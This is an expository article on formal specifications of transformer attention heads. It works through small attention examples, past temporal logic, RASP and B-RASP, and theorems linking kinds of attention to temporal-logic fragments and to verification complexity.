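# Formal specifications of attention heads and how they are checked

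## What an attention head computes and what a specification of it says

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. It then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it may read, computes a vector from each of them, and returns the weighted sum of those vectors. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads and Meta's Llama-3B has 672, according to *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026).

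Interpretability researchers usually describe heads in ordinary phrases such as "previous-token head". A formal specification replaces the phrase with a statement in a language with exact semantics, so that for a given head and input the statement is true or false, or has a defined score. These languages include temporal logic, the RASP family of small programming languages (whose operations imitate those of a transformer), ordinary Python, and symbolic rules. The literature is small and dates mostly from 2024 to 2026. In his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) says he knows of only a few works that verify transformers, and he leaves open what a useful specification for one would look like.

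### One head on four tokens

Bollig defines an attention head as three matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how much weight the first position gives to the second. The head then passes on the value.

Suppose a head reads the string a b c a, and each token enters as a vector that marks its letter: (1, 0, 0) for a, (0, 1, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c. In a trained model, the incoming vectors are much longer and also contain what earlier layers have added. Let the query matrix be (1.946, 0, 0) and the key matrix (0, 1, 0). Every a has the query 1.946, every b has the key 1, and all other queries and keys are 0. The value 1.946 is the natural logarithm of 7, rounded, and it makes the attention weights simple fractions.

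The score of position j for position i is the product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length, which is 1 here:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

For position 4 the scores are 0, 1.946, 0 and 0. A causal mask removes every position later than i, because a language model has to predict each token from what came before it. Softmax then turns the remaining scores into weights, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total:

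$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad A_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i$$

At position 4 the exponentials are 1, 7, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. At positions 2 and 3 the query is 0, so all scores tie and the weight spreads evenly. The matrix of these weights is the head's attention pattern on this string, and each of its rows sums to 1.

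Suppose the value matrix sends a to (1, 0), b to (0, 1) and c to (0, 0). The output at position i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. At position 4 that is 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.2, 0.7).

| Reading position | Weight on 1 (a) | Weight on 2 (b) | Weight on 3 (c) | Weight on 4 (a) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
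| 2 (b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 3 (c) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| 4 (a) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.7) |

Here a position can attend to itself, as in GPT-style models. Theorists often use a strict mask instead, which lets a position attend only to earlier positions. Li and Cotterell (2026) use a strict mask in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* and set all weights to zero when a position has nothing to attend to. With their mask, position 1 would return a zero vector, and the weight on b at position 4 would rise from 7/10 to 7/9.

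A layer runs several heads in parallel, multiplies each head's output by another matrix, and adds the results to the layer's input vectors. Later layers take this sum as input.

### Soft and hard attention

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position that the mask permits. This complicates proofs, so much of the theory replaces soft attention with an idealisation. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) uses unique hard attention, where the head reads only the position with the highest score and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or rightmost position in a tie. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tied positions. Bollig illustrates the difference with the scores 3, 7, 4 and 7. The leftmost rule gives the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), average-hard attention gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), and softmax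 gives roughly (0.01, 0.48, 0.02, 0.48).

In the four-token example, hard attention would put all of position 4's weight on the b. At positions 2 and 3, every score ties, so the tie rule determines where the weight goes. The leftmost rule puts it all on position 1, and the rightmost rule puts it all on the reading position itself.

The soft head's weights also depend on the length of the string. If a string of n tokens ends in a and contains one b, the soft head gives that b a weight of 7/(n + 6), which is 0.7 for four tokens and less than 0.07 for a hundred. Hard attention gives it a weight of 1 at any length. Larger scores narrow the gap. For example, tripling the query raises the weight on the b in the four-token string above 0.99. But for any fixed size of score, the weight approaches zero as the string gets longer.

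Yang and colleagues defend the idealisation on empirical grounds. They note that real transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions. They also point to parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Unique-hard-attention transformers cannot compute parity. Researchers have constructed soft-attention transformers that can, but transformers do not learn to do so in practice, so on this task the idealised model is closer to trained models than the full class of soft-attention transformers is. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, are more cautious about the average-hard variant. They write that nobody knows whether softmax attention can simulate it or the other way round, so a result about what average-hard attention can do does not automatically apply to softmax attention.

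### Pattern, movement and effect

A specification of a head can describe its attention pattern, the information its values move from one position to another, or the effect of its output on the model's prediction. Small changes to the example show that a correct description of the pattern does not determine the other two.

If we keep the query and key matrices but change the value matrix so that every token has the value (1, 0), the attention pattern stays the same, with 0.7 of position 4's weight on the b. Because the weights sum to 1 and the values are all the same, the output is (1, 0) at every position of every string, so it carries no information about the b even though the head attends to it.

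With the original values restored, the head's output is (0.2, 0.7), which the model uses in its prediction. A language model gives every candidate token a logit, a raw score that a final softmax turns into a probability. If the model adds three times the second coordinate of the head's output to the logit of b, that logit rises by 2.1 and the odds of b against any other token go up about eightfold. If the multiplier is minus three, the odds fall by the same factor, even though the head's pattern and movement are the same.

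Trained models contain such pairs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom handed the book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". Some heads, which the paper calls name movers, attend to a name and raise its logit. Two others, the negative name movers, share the name movers' other properties but write in the direction opposite to the names they attend to. The paper's copy score measures how reliably a head's value and output matrices reproduce a name. With the sign of the combined matrix flipped, the negative name movers score 98%, against 12% for an average head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same contrast in Pythia-160M, another small language model, where head 1 in layer 9 has attention patterns like those of the name movers but lowers the logits of the names it attends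 to.

Movement can also stay fixed while the attention pattern varies. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents MAPS, a method that classifies a head using only its weights, not its attention patterns. It labels all three name movers in GPT-2 small as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them. How strongly such a head attends to a name may still change with the context, so the classification describes the head's effect on a name it attends to, but not when it attends to one.

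A head can also affect the model's output indirectly. In the Pythia-160M circuit, S-inhibition heads help produce the right name by steering the name movers' attention away from the giver. A specification of a head's effect therefore has to state whether it means the head's direct contribution to the logits or all effects of its output, including those through later heads.

### Past temporal logic

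Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for statements about sequences. Computer scientists mostly use it to describe the successive states of a running program, but the sequence can also be a string of tokens, where earlier tokens are the past. Every formula is true or false at each position. Yang and colleagues write $w, i \models \varphi$ for "the formula φ is true at position i of the string w".

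The simplest formulas are atoms. $Q_a$ is true at a position if the token there is a. The Boolean connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or) combine formulas at a single position. Past LTL adds operators that look back:

- Yφ ("yesterday") is true at i if there is a position i − 1 and φ is true there.
- Pφ ("past") is true at i if φ is true at some position before i.
- φ S ψ ("since") is true at i if ψ is true at some earlier position j and φ is true at every position strictly between j and i.

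On the string a b c a, with ⊤ for the formula that is always true, this gives:

| Formula | In words | 1 (a) | 2 (b) | 3 (c) | 4 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_a$ | the token here is a | true | false | false | true |
| $Q_b$ | the token here is b | false | true | false | false |
| Y$Q_a$ | the token just before is a | false | true | false | false |
| P$Q_b$ | some earlier token is b | false | false | true | true |
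| $Q_a$ S $Q_b$ | there is an earlier b, with only a's since | false | false | true | false |
| $Q_c$ S $Q_b$ | there is an earlier b, with only c's since | false | false | true | true |
| ¬P⊤ | no position comes before this one | true | false | false | false |

The two "since" rows differ at position 4. The only b is at position 2, and the only token between positions 2 and 4 is a c, which makes the second formula true and the first false. No token lies between positions 2 and 3, so both formulas are true at position 3.

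Strict since can express the other two operators. Yφ is the same as ⊥ S φ, because ⊥ is always false and so no position can lie between the current one and the one where φ holds. Pφ is the same as ⊤ S φ, because ⊤ is always true and so puts no restriction on the positions between. Li and Cotterell relate Y and P more directly, with Pφ equivalent to "Yφ or YYφ or YYYφ", and so on without limit. The grammar in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) has Y, S and "historically", which requires a formula to be true throughout the past. Under the strict reading of P, ¬P¬φ expresses "historically φ".

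Authors differ on details that change truth values, so a formula copied from one paper to another can change its meaning. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026), which comes from the study of running programs, uses a reflexive since, which allows the position where ψ holds to be the current one. In the usual reflexive definition, φ must also hold at the current position if ψ was true only earlier, so $Q_a$ S $Q_b$ would be true only at position 2 of the string above. Yang and colleagues note that the reflexive operators are as expressive as the strict ones once the logic also has "previous" and "next".

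Papers that use formulas to classify whole strings also have to choose the position at which to evaluate each formula. Yang and colleagues evaluate at the last token, so $Q_a$ picks out the strings that end in a. Li and Cotterell evaluate just after the last token, so the formula for the same strings is Y$Q_a$. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also adds an unlabelled endpoint after the string, and connects its strict reading of P with strict attention masking.

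### Why this logic suits causal attention

Yang and Chiang argue that temporal logic is a natural specification language for masked attention. If a formula uses only past operators, its truth at position i does not depend on any later position. The causal mask restricts a head's output at position i in the same way.

Their other main reason is the number of positions a statement handles at once. Before any quantifier binds its variables, the first-order statement "x is an a, y is a later b, and z is a c between them" has a truth value for every triple of positions. That makes 64 values for four tokens and a billion for a thousand. A formula with k free variables needs n^k values for a string of n tokens, but a transformer has only n vectors in each layer and n² attention weights, because each score involves two positions. A temporal formula has one truth value per position, as in the rows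 of the table above, and refers to a second position only inside an operator. When Yang and Chiang build a transformer from formulas, they store each subformula's truth value at a position in coordinates of that position's vector.

They add the practical reason that formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, already uses temporal logics widely, so a firm link between these logics and transformers could let the two fields share ideas.

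The argument shows that past LTL formulas and attention heads have the same form, but they still differ in two ways. A formula is either true or false, while soft attention weights are graded. A formula also classifies one position at a time, while an attention pattern relates pairs of positions. Specifying a pattern therefore requires a condition on the reading position, a condition on the positions it reads, and a rule for the weights. For the example head, these are $Q_a$, $Q_b$ and a ratio of seven to one.

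### Labels, tests and proofs

Three kinds of head come up throughout the literature. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. When nothing else matches, a sink-dominated head puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a position that is usually the first token. Hayes and colleagues found that programs that attend mainly to the first token fit a substantial fraction of the heads in GPT-2. They read their replacement experiments in TinyLlama-1.1B as evidence that the contribution of many sink-dominated heads is nearly removable.

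The labels for attention heads are looser than they sound. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studies a model that solves arithmetic puzzles with a target number in the prompt. It calls heads "previous-token heads" if they put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model has produced the right answer, and finds 33 of them among 576. The target can be far back in the text, so a head that attends to the immediately preceding token may never attend to the target.

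Even when a test names the right position, its result depends on the threshold. In the four-token example, the weight on the previous token is 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and 0.1 at position 4. The head therefore passes the test "at least 10% on the previous token" at every position that has one, although its matrices contain nothing about order. With a threshold of one half, it fails at positions 3 and 4.

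In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier work was vague about what counts as an induction head. They had used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. In the later paper they define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. After A B … A, the head must increase the likelihood of B. Using random tokens rules out heads that only attend to words likely to come next in ordinary text. The measurements still form a continuum, so classifying heads requires choosing a threshold.

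The choice of inputs matters as much as the threshold. At position 4 of a b c a, an induction head would attend to position 2 because the token there follows an earlier a, while the example head attends to position 2 because the token there is b. The rows for $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ in the table of formulas are identical, so this string does not distinguish the two descriptions. On a c b a, the induction head would attend to the c at position 2, and the example head to the b at position 3.

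Testing checks a specification on sampled inputs, while verification proves that it holds for every input in a stated set. One possible specification of the example head is that more than half the weight goes to b's wherever $Q_a$ ∧ P$Q_b$ is true. If position n holds an a and m of the tokens before it are b's, the b's have a combined weight of 7m/(n + 6m), which exceeds one half exactly when n is less than 8m. This calculation verifies the specification for every string of at most seven tokens. The specification fails at the last position of b a a a a a a a, where the b receives exactly half the weight. Tests on strings of up to seven tokens would all pass and miss this failure. Under hard attention the specification holds at every length, so a theorem about hard attention does not by itself verify a soft head.

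Authors do not always distinguish between the two words. Hayes and colleagues call programs "formally verifiable", and people can prove things about programs, but their own checks are tests. They compare predicted attention patterns with real ones on held-out stories, and they replace heads with programs to measure the change in the model's performance.

Bollig attributes much of the difficulty of verifying neural networks to writing the specification. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, so verifiers check properties they can state, such as robustness to small changes in the input. A claim about an attention pattern is easier to specify because the weights are explicit numbers, but it is still hard to prove. The general transformer architecture can simulate any computer program, and Bollig concludes that researchers must first find restricted architectures for which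 an algorithm can decide interesting properties.

Some of the evidence on formal specifications of heads comes from theorems about idealised attention, which cover all strings but no particular trained model. Work closer to real models includes temporal-logic formulas that researchers can score against a single head, and programs and rules that they fit to the attention patterns of whole models. Researchers also intervene on the network to test whether a description captures what a head contributes to the output. Proofs about trained weights aim for full verification, though only for small models or restricted claims. Empirical studies of heads supply most of the labels that a specification might make exact. They also include a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all.

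## Theorems that equate kinds of attention with temporal logics

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, such as all strings that end in a. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others, usually based on the sign of a number computed from the last position's vector. A temporal formula defines the language of strings on which it is true at an agreed position. For several kinds of attention, researchers have proved that transformers recognise exactly the languages defined by formulas of a particular temporal logic. Many of the proofs use, as an intermediate step, a small programming language in which a single line expresses the computation of an idealised head.

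### RASP and B-RASP

RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, represents an attention head as two operations, select and aggregate. Select compares a query at each position i with a key at each position j, using a predicate such as "equal" or "less than", and returns a grid of true and false entries. For each i, aggregate then averages the values at the positions select marked true. To compute the fraction of tokens so far that are a's, a program selects every j up to i and aggregates a 1 for each a and a 0 for every other token. On the string a b c a, the result is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If the program selects only j = i − 1, aggregate copies the value of the preceding token.

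The grid corresponds to a head's attention pattern, and the average to the information the head moves. But RASP is more permissive than a real transformer. Yang and Chiang point out that it assumes average-hard attention and lets a program select by any relation between two values, while a real head can select only by the product of a query and a key. RASP also lets the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately between attention steps, compute any computable function.

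B-RASP, or Boolean RASP, is the stricter version that Yang and colleagues use to prove their theorem about hard attention. Its only data are truth values, one per position. A program starts with the atoms $Q_a$, $Q_b$ and so on, and each line computes a new row of truth values. A line can combine existing rows with "and", "or" and "not", or it can apply an attention operation:

$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\,M(i,j),\ S(i,j)\,]\ V(i,j) : D(i)$$

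- M is the mask. It permits earlier positions (j < i), later positions (j > i) or all positions.
- S is the score predicate, a Boolean combination of truth values at i and j.
- The triangle is the tie-break. ▶ picks the rightmost position that passes both the mask and the score predicate, and ◀ picks the leftmost.
- V is the value, which the operation evaluates at the chosen position and returns.
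- D is the default, which it returns if no position passes.

The line ▶ⱼ [j < i, true] $Q_a$(j) : false is true wherever the preceding token is an a. Every earlier position satisfies the score predicate, so the tie-break alone determines that the previous token is selected.

Score predicates that involve both the attending and the attended position can express matching. Yang and colleagues give a program for strings like a3b2b1a2, in which letters and digits alternate. At each digit, the program outputs the digit that followed the latest earlier occurrence of the same letter, so at the final 2 it outputs 3. Three lines of the program record the letter just before each position. Further lines then let each digit attend to the nearest earlier position preceded by the same letter and copy the digit there, much as induction heads do.

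### From attention to "since"

Suppose a head reads the nearest earlier position where some condition f is true, and reports whether v is true there. In B-RASP this is ▶ⱼ [j < i, f(j)] v(j) : false. The equivalent formula of past temporal logic is

$$(\neg f)\ \mathbf{S}\ (f \wedge v)$$

To see why, let j be the nearest position before i where f is true. If v is true at j, then f ∧ v is true at j and f is false at every position strictly between j and i, so the formula is true at i. Conversely, if the formula is true at i, then f ∧ v is true at some earlier position j, and f is false at every position strictly between j and i. So j is the nearest earlier position where f is true, and v is true there.

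An example is the string b c a c b a, where f means "the token is an a or a b" and v means "the token is a b". The alphabet contains only a, b and c, so ¬f means "the token is a c" and the formula becomes $Q_c$ S $Q_b$.

| | 1 (b) | 2 (c) | 3 (a) | 4 (c) | 5 (b) | 6 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier a or b | none | 1 (b) | 1 (b) | 3 (a) | 3 (a) | 5 (b) |
| $Q_c$ S $Q_b$ | false | true | true | false | false | true |
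| P$Q_b$ | false | true | true | true | true | true |

The formula is true exactly where the nearest earlier a or b is a b. The weaker formula P$Q_b$ is wrongly true at positions 4 and 5, because it holds whenever there is an earlier b, even if an a has come in between. The translation also needs the strict reading of "since". Under the reflexive reading, a position that holds an a or a b would count as its own nearest match, and the row of truth values would move one place to the left.

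At position 1 the head has nothing to read and returns its default. If the default is a condition d instead of "false", the full translation is

$$\big((\neg f)\ \mathbf{S}\ (f \wedge v)\big)\ \vee\ (\neg \mathbf{P} f \wedge d)$$

This covers conditions on j alone. When the score predicate also depends on the reading position i, Yang and colleagues split it into cases, one for each combination of the relevant truth values at i. Fixing those values turns the predicate into a condition on j, which gives one "since" formula per case. The complete formula selects the case that applies at i. With k relevant truth values, there can be 2^k cases.

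Translating a leftmost head does not require "since". The earliest position with f is the only one where f is true and Pf is false, so "the earliest f has property v" translates to P(f ∧ ¬Pf ∧ v).

### From formulas to attention layers

The converse starts from a formula φ S ψ and looks for an attention operation that computes it. It is enough to read the nearest earlier position that settles the question, which is one where ψ is true or φ is false:

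$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\,j < i,\ \neg\varphi(j) \vee \psi(j)\,]\ \psi(j) : \text{false}$$

If ψ is true at that position, φ has held ever since and the formula is true. If ψ is false there, φ must be false too, so no earlier ψ can make the formula true. If no such position exists, ψ has never been true, and the default is correct. Atoms and connectives need no attention, so this one line lets B-RASP compute every past formula.

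Yang and colleagues then turn each line into weights, storing each truth value as a 1 or a 0 in a position's vector. A feed-forward network prepares a query and a key whose product is 1 if the score predicate is true and 0 if it is false, and a hard-attention head reads the rightmost position with the highest score. Such a head reads a position even when every score is 0, so the construction ensures that reading a position that fails the score predicate yields the default value. It also flags the first position, where the strict mask leaves nothing to read.

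Translating a transformer back into B-RASP relies on the model having only finitely many possible vectors. In a hard-attention layer, the output at a position depends on two vectors from the layer below, the position's own and the one it reads. If the model has no position encodings (numbers added to mark each token's position), the number of possible vectors is therefore finite, however long the string is. For a two-letter alphabet, the proof gives an upper bound of 8 vectors after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three. So B-RASP can store each number in these vectors as a fixed number of bits.

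Other researchers have built compilers that produce actual networks. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) turns a subset of RASP into a standard transformer. According to Yang and Chiang, it restricts which selectors a program may use, requires a maximum string length, and only approximates some position-wise operations. The source program is a known correct description of the compiled network, so researchers can use the network to test interpretability methods. Compilation shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

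### The equivalences and their assumptions

Together, the two translations show that transformers with unique hard attention, strict masks and no position encodings recognise exactly the languages that LTL defines. These are the star-free languages, which one can build from individual tokens by union, by joining strings end to end, and by complement (taking every string outside a set), without the star that stands for "any number of repetitions". The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab and so on, is star-free even though it is written with a star. It is the set of strings that do not start with b, do not end in a, and contain neither aa nor bb, and complement can express all of these conditions. The language (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length, is not star-free, and neither is parity.

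Yang and colleagues show that rightmost attention to earlier positions is enough for this result if the model answers at the last position. Other changes to the assumptions matter more. If every head lets a position attend to itself, the model cannot distinguish a token from an immediate repetition of it, so it can no longer recognize (ab)*. Sinusoidal position encodings with rational frequencies let the model recognize (aa)*, but not parity. Each additional layer also adds power, because a layer corresponds to one level of nested temporal operators. For example, k is the minimum number of layers needed to decide whether a string contains k a's with only c's, if anything, between them.

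The tie-break also matters. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unique Hard Attention* that transformers with the same strict future mask, but whose heads all break ties to the left, have only the expressive power of the fragment of LTL whose single temporal operator is P. Such a head cannot in general read the previous token. The previous position is always the rightmost one the mask allows, so the head would read it only if every position before it failed the score predicate, and no predicate can ensure that at every position.

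*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) shows that soft-attention transformers with fixed precision, strict masks and no position encodings also recognise exactly the languages of LTL with P alone. Fixed precision means that every number comes from a finite set, as it does on real hardware. Very small weights then round to zero, so a head can give non-zero weight to only a bounded number of positions.

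The hard part of the proof is computing Pψ when ψ has been true at too many earlier positions. Suppose ψ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5, and a head's weights round to zero if it spreads them over more than one position. At positions 2 and 3, a head that attends evenly to every earlier position where ψ is true detects the ψ at position 1. At positions 4 and 5, it must attend to both 1 and 3, so it detects nothing. Li and Cotterell add a second layer, whose head attends only to earlier positions where ψ is true and the first head detected something. Only position 3 qualifies, and the second head detects it at positions 4 and 5. Together, the two heads compute Pψ correctly at every position.

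They also trained transformers of this design on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five languages inside the fragment, at least one of 15 runs reached 100% accuracy. No run did so for any of the seven languages outside it. The best accuracy was 52.1% on parity and 64.8% on recognising strings by their last token. LSTMs, an older type of network, reached 100% on all twelve languages, so the training data were sufficient.

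These results match the theorem's predictions, but rounding cannot have caused the failures. Li and Cotterell note that the test strings were short enough for a head to cover every earlier position without losing any weight to rounding. The failures are therefore better evidence of which solutions training finds than of a limit the models had reached. A model can also fail to recognise a language and still make good predictions about it. In a next-token version of the task, the best transformer got 98.3% of its predictions right on a language outside the fragment.

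The failure on last tokens depends partly on Li and Cotterell's convention of reading the answer just after the last token. At that position, P can express that an a occurred earlier, but not that the last token was an a.

In their 2026 paper on local attention, Li and Cotterell keep the assumptions of fixed precision and strict masks but let some heads read only the k positions before their own. A transformer with only these local heads matches LTL with the operator $\mathbf{Y}^{\le k}$, which is true if a formula held at at least one of the last k positions. A transformer with both global and local heads matches LTL with both P and $\mathbf{Y}^{\le k}$. The mixture is more expressive than either kind of head alone, because local heads cannot recognise the strings that start with *a* and global heads cannot recognise those that end in *a*.

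A head with a one-token window is the most expressive because the position it reads is always known. A head with a larger window can detect a b among the last few tokens but cannot tell where it is. However, replacing a single k-local head may take k layers of one-token heads. Even the mixture cannot compute "since" in general. For example, it fails on balanced brackets that nest two deep, which form a star-free language.

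Li and Cotterell also trained small GPT-2-style models on ordinary English text. Replacing half the heads with one-token local heads lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the position encoding. They describe this as a small-scale sanity check.

With unlimited precision, soft attention can count. Yang and Chiang define a temporal logic with terms such as #[$Q_a$], the number of a's up to and including the current position, and formulas that compare such terms. The logic can express balanced brackets of any depth by requiring that the string has as many closing as opening brackets and that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets. It can also express "n a's, then n b's, then n c's", which no LTL formula can. A head counts by spreading its weight evenly over a start symbol and the i tokens so far, so that the average it outputs is the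 count divided by i + 1. Yang and Chiang prove that every formula of this logic compiles into a soft-attention transformer that works on inputs of any length. They also define an equivalent programming language, C-RASP.

This is consistent with the theorem about fixed precision. In a string of a thousand tokens, the averages for 500 and 501 a's differ by about a thousandth, and the difference made by one extra a shrinks as strings get longer. Fixed precision allows only finitely many values, so eventually it cannot distinguish such averages.

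The "since" operator is harder for soft attention, because a head has to concentrate on one position however many others compete with it. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible if either the attention scores or the position encodings grow with the length of the string. One construction adds a small bonus for later positions, so that ties go to the rightmost position, and multiplies all scores by a factor proportional to the length n. When scores and values are either 0 or 1, the paper's bound guarantees an error of at most one quarter if the factor is about 5.5n, or roughly 550 for a hundred tokens. A feed-forward network can then round the result to 0 or 1. Standard softmax attention has no such scaling, so the result applies to a modified transformer or one with unusual position encodings.

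| Source | Attention | Further assumptions | Matching logic | Example out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 (conference version) | Unique hard, rightmost | Strict mask, no position encodings | LTL with S (star-free languages) | Even number of a's |
| Same | Unique hard | Non-strict masks only, no position encodings | LTL with reflexive operators only | (ab)* |
| Jerad and colleagues, 2025 | Unique hard, leftmost only | Strict mask, no position encodings | LTL with P | (ab)* |
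| Li and Cotterell, 2025 | Soft, global | Fixed precision, strict mask, no position encodings | LTL with P | Strings that end in a |
| Li and Cotterell, 2026 | Soft, window of k | As above | LTL with $\mathbf{Y}^{\le k}$ | Strings that start with a |
| Same | Soft, global and window of k | As above | LTL with P and $\mathbf{Y}^{\le k}$ | Brackets nested two deep |
| Yang and Chiang, 2024 | Soft, global | Unlimited precision, start symbol | At least the counting logic | No exact limit proved |

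### How large the formula can get

An equivalence theorem guarantees that a formula exists, but the formula may be too long to write down. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove that any transformer with unique hard attention translates into an LTL formula at most exponentially larger than itself, whereas the earlier translation through B-RASP allowed a doubly exponential increase. They also prove that for some families of transformers, even the shortest equivalent formula is exponentially larger. In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

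The lower bound comes from transformers that check very long calculations. In strings like 0000a#0001b#0010a#, each block holds a four-bit number, a letter and a # sign. One B-RASP line lets each # attend to the previous # and check that the number has gone up by one. Another line can attend to the latest earlier block with the same number. If the string counts through all the numbers repeatedly, each pass forms a row of a table, and this second line compares an entry with the one above it.

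With n-bit numbers, each row has 2^n columns. This is enough space to write out, step by step, the run of a machine with a 2^n-bit counter. The transformer accepts only complete and correct runs, so the shortest string it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ tokens, while its size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that length is a number with 309 digits. If an LTL formula is true on some string, it is true on one whose length is at most exponential in the size of the formula. A formula equivalent to this transformer must therefore be exponentially large in n.

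Attention can be more compact than LTL partly because a head can compare two n-bit numbers with a single product of query and key. An LTL formula describes one position at a time, so the direct translation needs a separate case for each of the 2^n numbers. Similarly, the formula for any head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token needs a case for every token in the vocabulary.

Verifying that every string a transformer accepts satisfies a formula means showing that it accepts no string on which the formula is false. The simplest version is emptiness, checking whether a transformer accepts any string at all. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. An algorithm can solve it with memory exponential in the size of the transformer, and it is as hard as any problem solvable within that bound. They add that, under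 standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is equally hard. If all heads read earlier positions and break ties to the left, emptiness is in a lower class, NEXP, the problems solvable in nondeterministic exponential time.

The abstract of Bergsträßer and colleagues' paper refers to "fixed-precision transformers", but the theorems concern unique hard attention. They leave the succinctness of softmax attention to future work. They report that Sälzer and colleagues found verification undecidable for softmax attention without position encodings when precision is finite but unbounded, which means that no algorithm can answer every case.

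These are worst-case results. The hardness proof relies on transformers that implement enormous counters, and there is no evidence that trained language models contain them. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters, where verification might take less computation. They also note that practical tools already exist for simpler neural networks whose verification is hard in theory, but largely not for transformers.

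### From whole models to a trained head

All of these theorems compare a class of whole models with a class of languages. They show which languages a model can recognise with suitable weights, but not which weights training will find or what a particular head in a trained model does.

Even a complete description of a model's answers does not determine which positions its heads attend to. Suppose a model has to decide whether a b has occurred earlier, which P$Q_b$ expresses. On the string b c b a, a leftmost head at the final position would read position 1, a rightmost head would read position 3, and an average-hard head would divide its weight between them. All three return the correct answer on every string, so P$Q_b$ correctly describes each head's output but does not specify which attention pattern produced it.

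For transformers with hard attention, the translation by Yang and colleagues gives a formula for every bit of every vector at every position, so each head's output has an exact description, though it may be very long. The proof requires that only finitely many vectors can occur across all string lengths. Trained models use soft attention and usually have position encodings outside the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

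The theorems also concern strings of unlimited length, while a language model reads a limited number of tokens. P can express much more when the length is bounded. The formula P⊤ ∧ ¬PP⊤ is true only at position 2, and similar formulas identify every other position. A formula for Yφ on strings of up to a thousand tokens can therefore list a thousand cases of the form "this is position 8, and φ was true at position 7". So a missing operator rules out a single formula for all lengths, but a correct, though unwieldy, description is still possible within one context window.

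The theorems could still help an investigator decide which operators to look for. For example, the 2024 paper on simulating hard attention by Yang and colleagues pairs "previous" and "next" with heads that pick out adjacent tokens, "since" and "until" with heads that choose among several matches, such as induction heads, and counting with tasks such as finding the majority token. Jerad and colleagues also connect the theory to the observed difficulty transformers have with tasks in which a "read" instruction must return the symbol from the latest "write". P cannot express such tasks, which need "since". Jerad and colleagues suggest that position encodings that favour recent tokens may help because they imitate a rightmost tie-break.

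The reply is sound as long as investigators use the list of operators only as a source of hypotheses, because the list does not cover everything a trained head can do. The 2025 theorem on soft attention excludes Y, so an investigator who relied on it would not look for previous-token heads, which are among the most familiar heads in trained models. These heads are possible because position encodings let a head find the previous token directly. The formula for a given head has to come from observing that head, and only an intervention on the network can show whether the rest of the model uses what the formula, or an equivalent B-RASP program, describes.

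In the hard-attention model, one attention step adds at most one level of nested temporal operators. A first-layer head can therefore select positions only by their tokens and, if the model has position encodings, by their place in the string. A head that selects positions by what came before them, as an induction head does, needs an earlier layer to record that information. If a proposed formula for a first-layer head requires such information, the formula or the interpretation of the head is probably wrong.

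## Writing and scoring a temporal-logic specification for one head

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have written temporal formulas for single heads of a pretrained language model, scored them against the heads' attention patterns, and published the results. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys research that connects transformers with logic, but that research is about what transformers can do, not what particular trained heads do.

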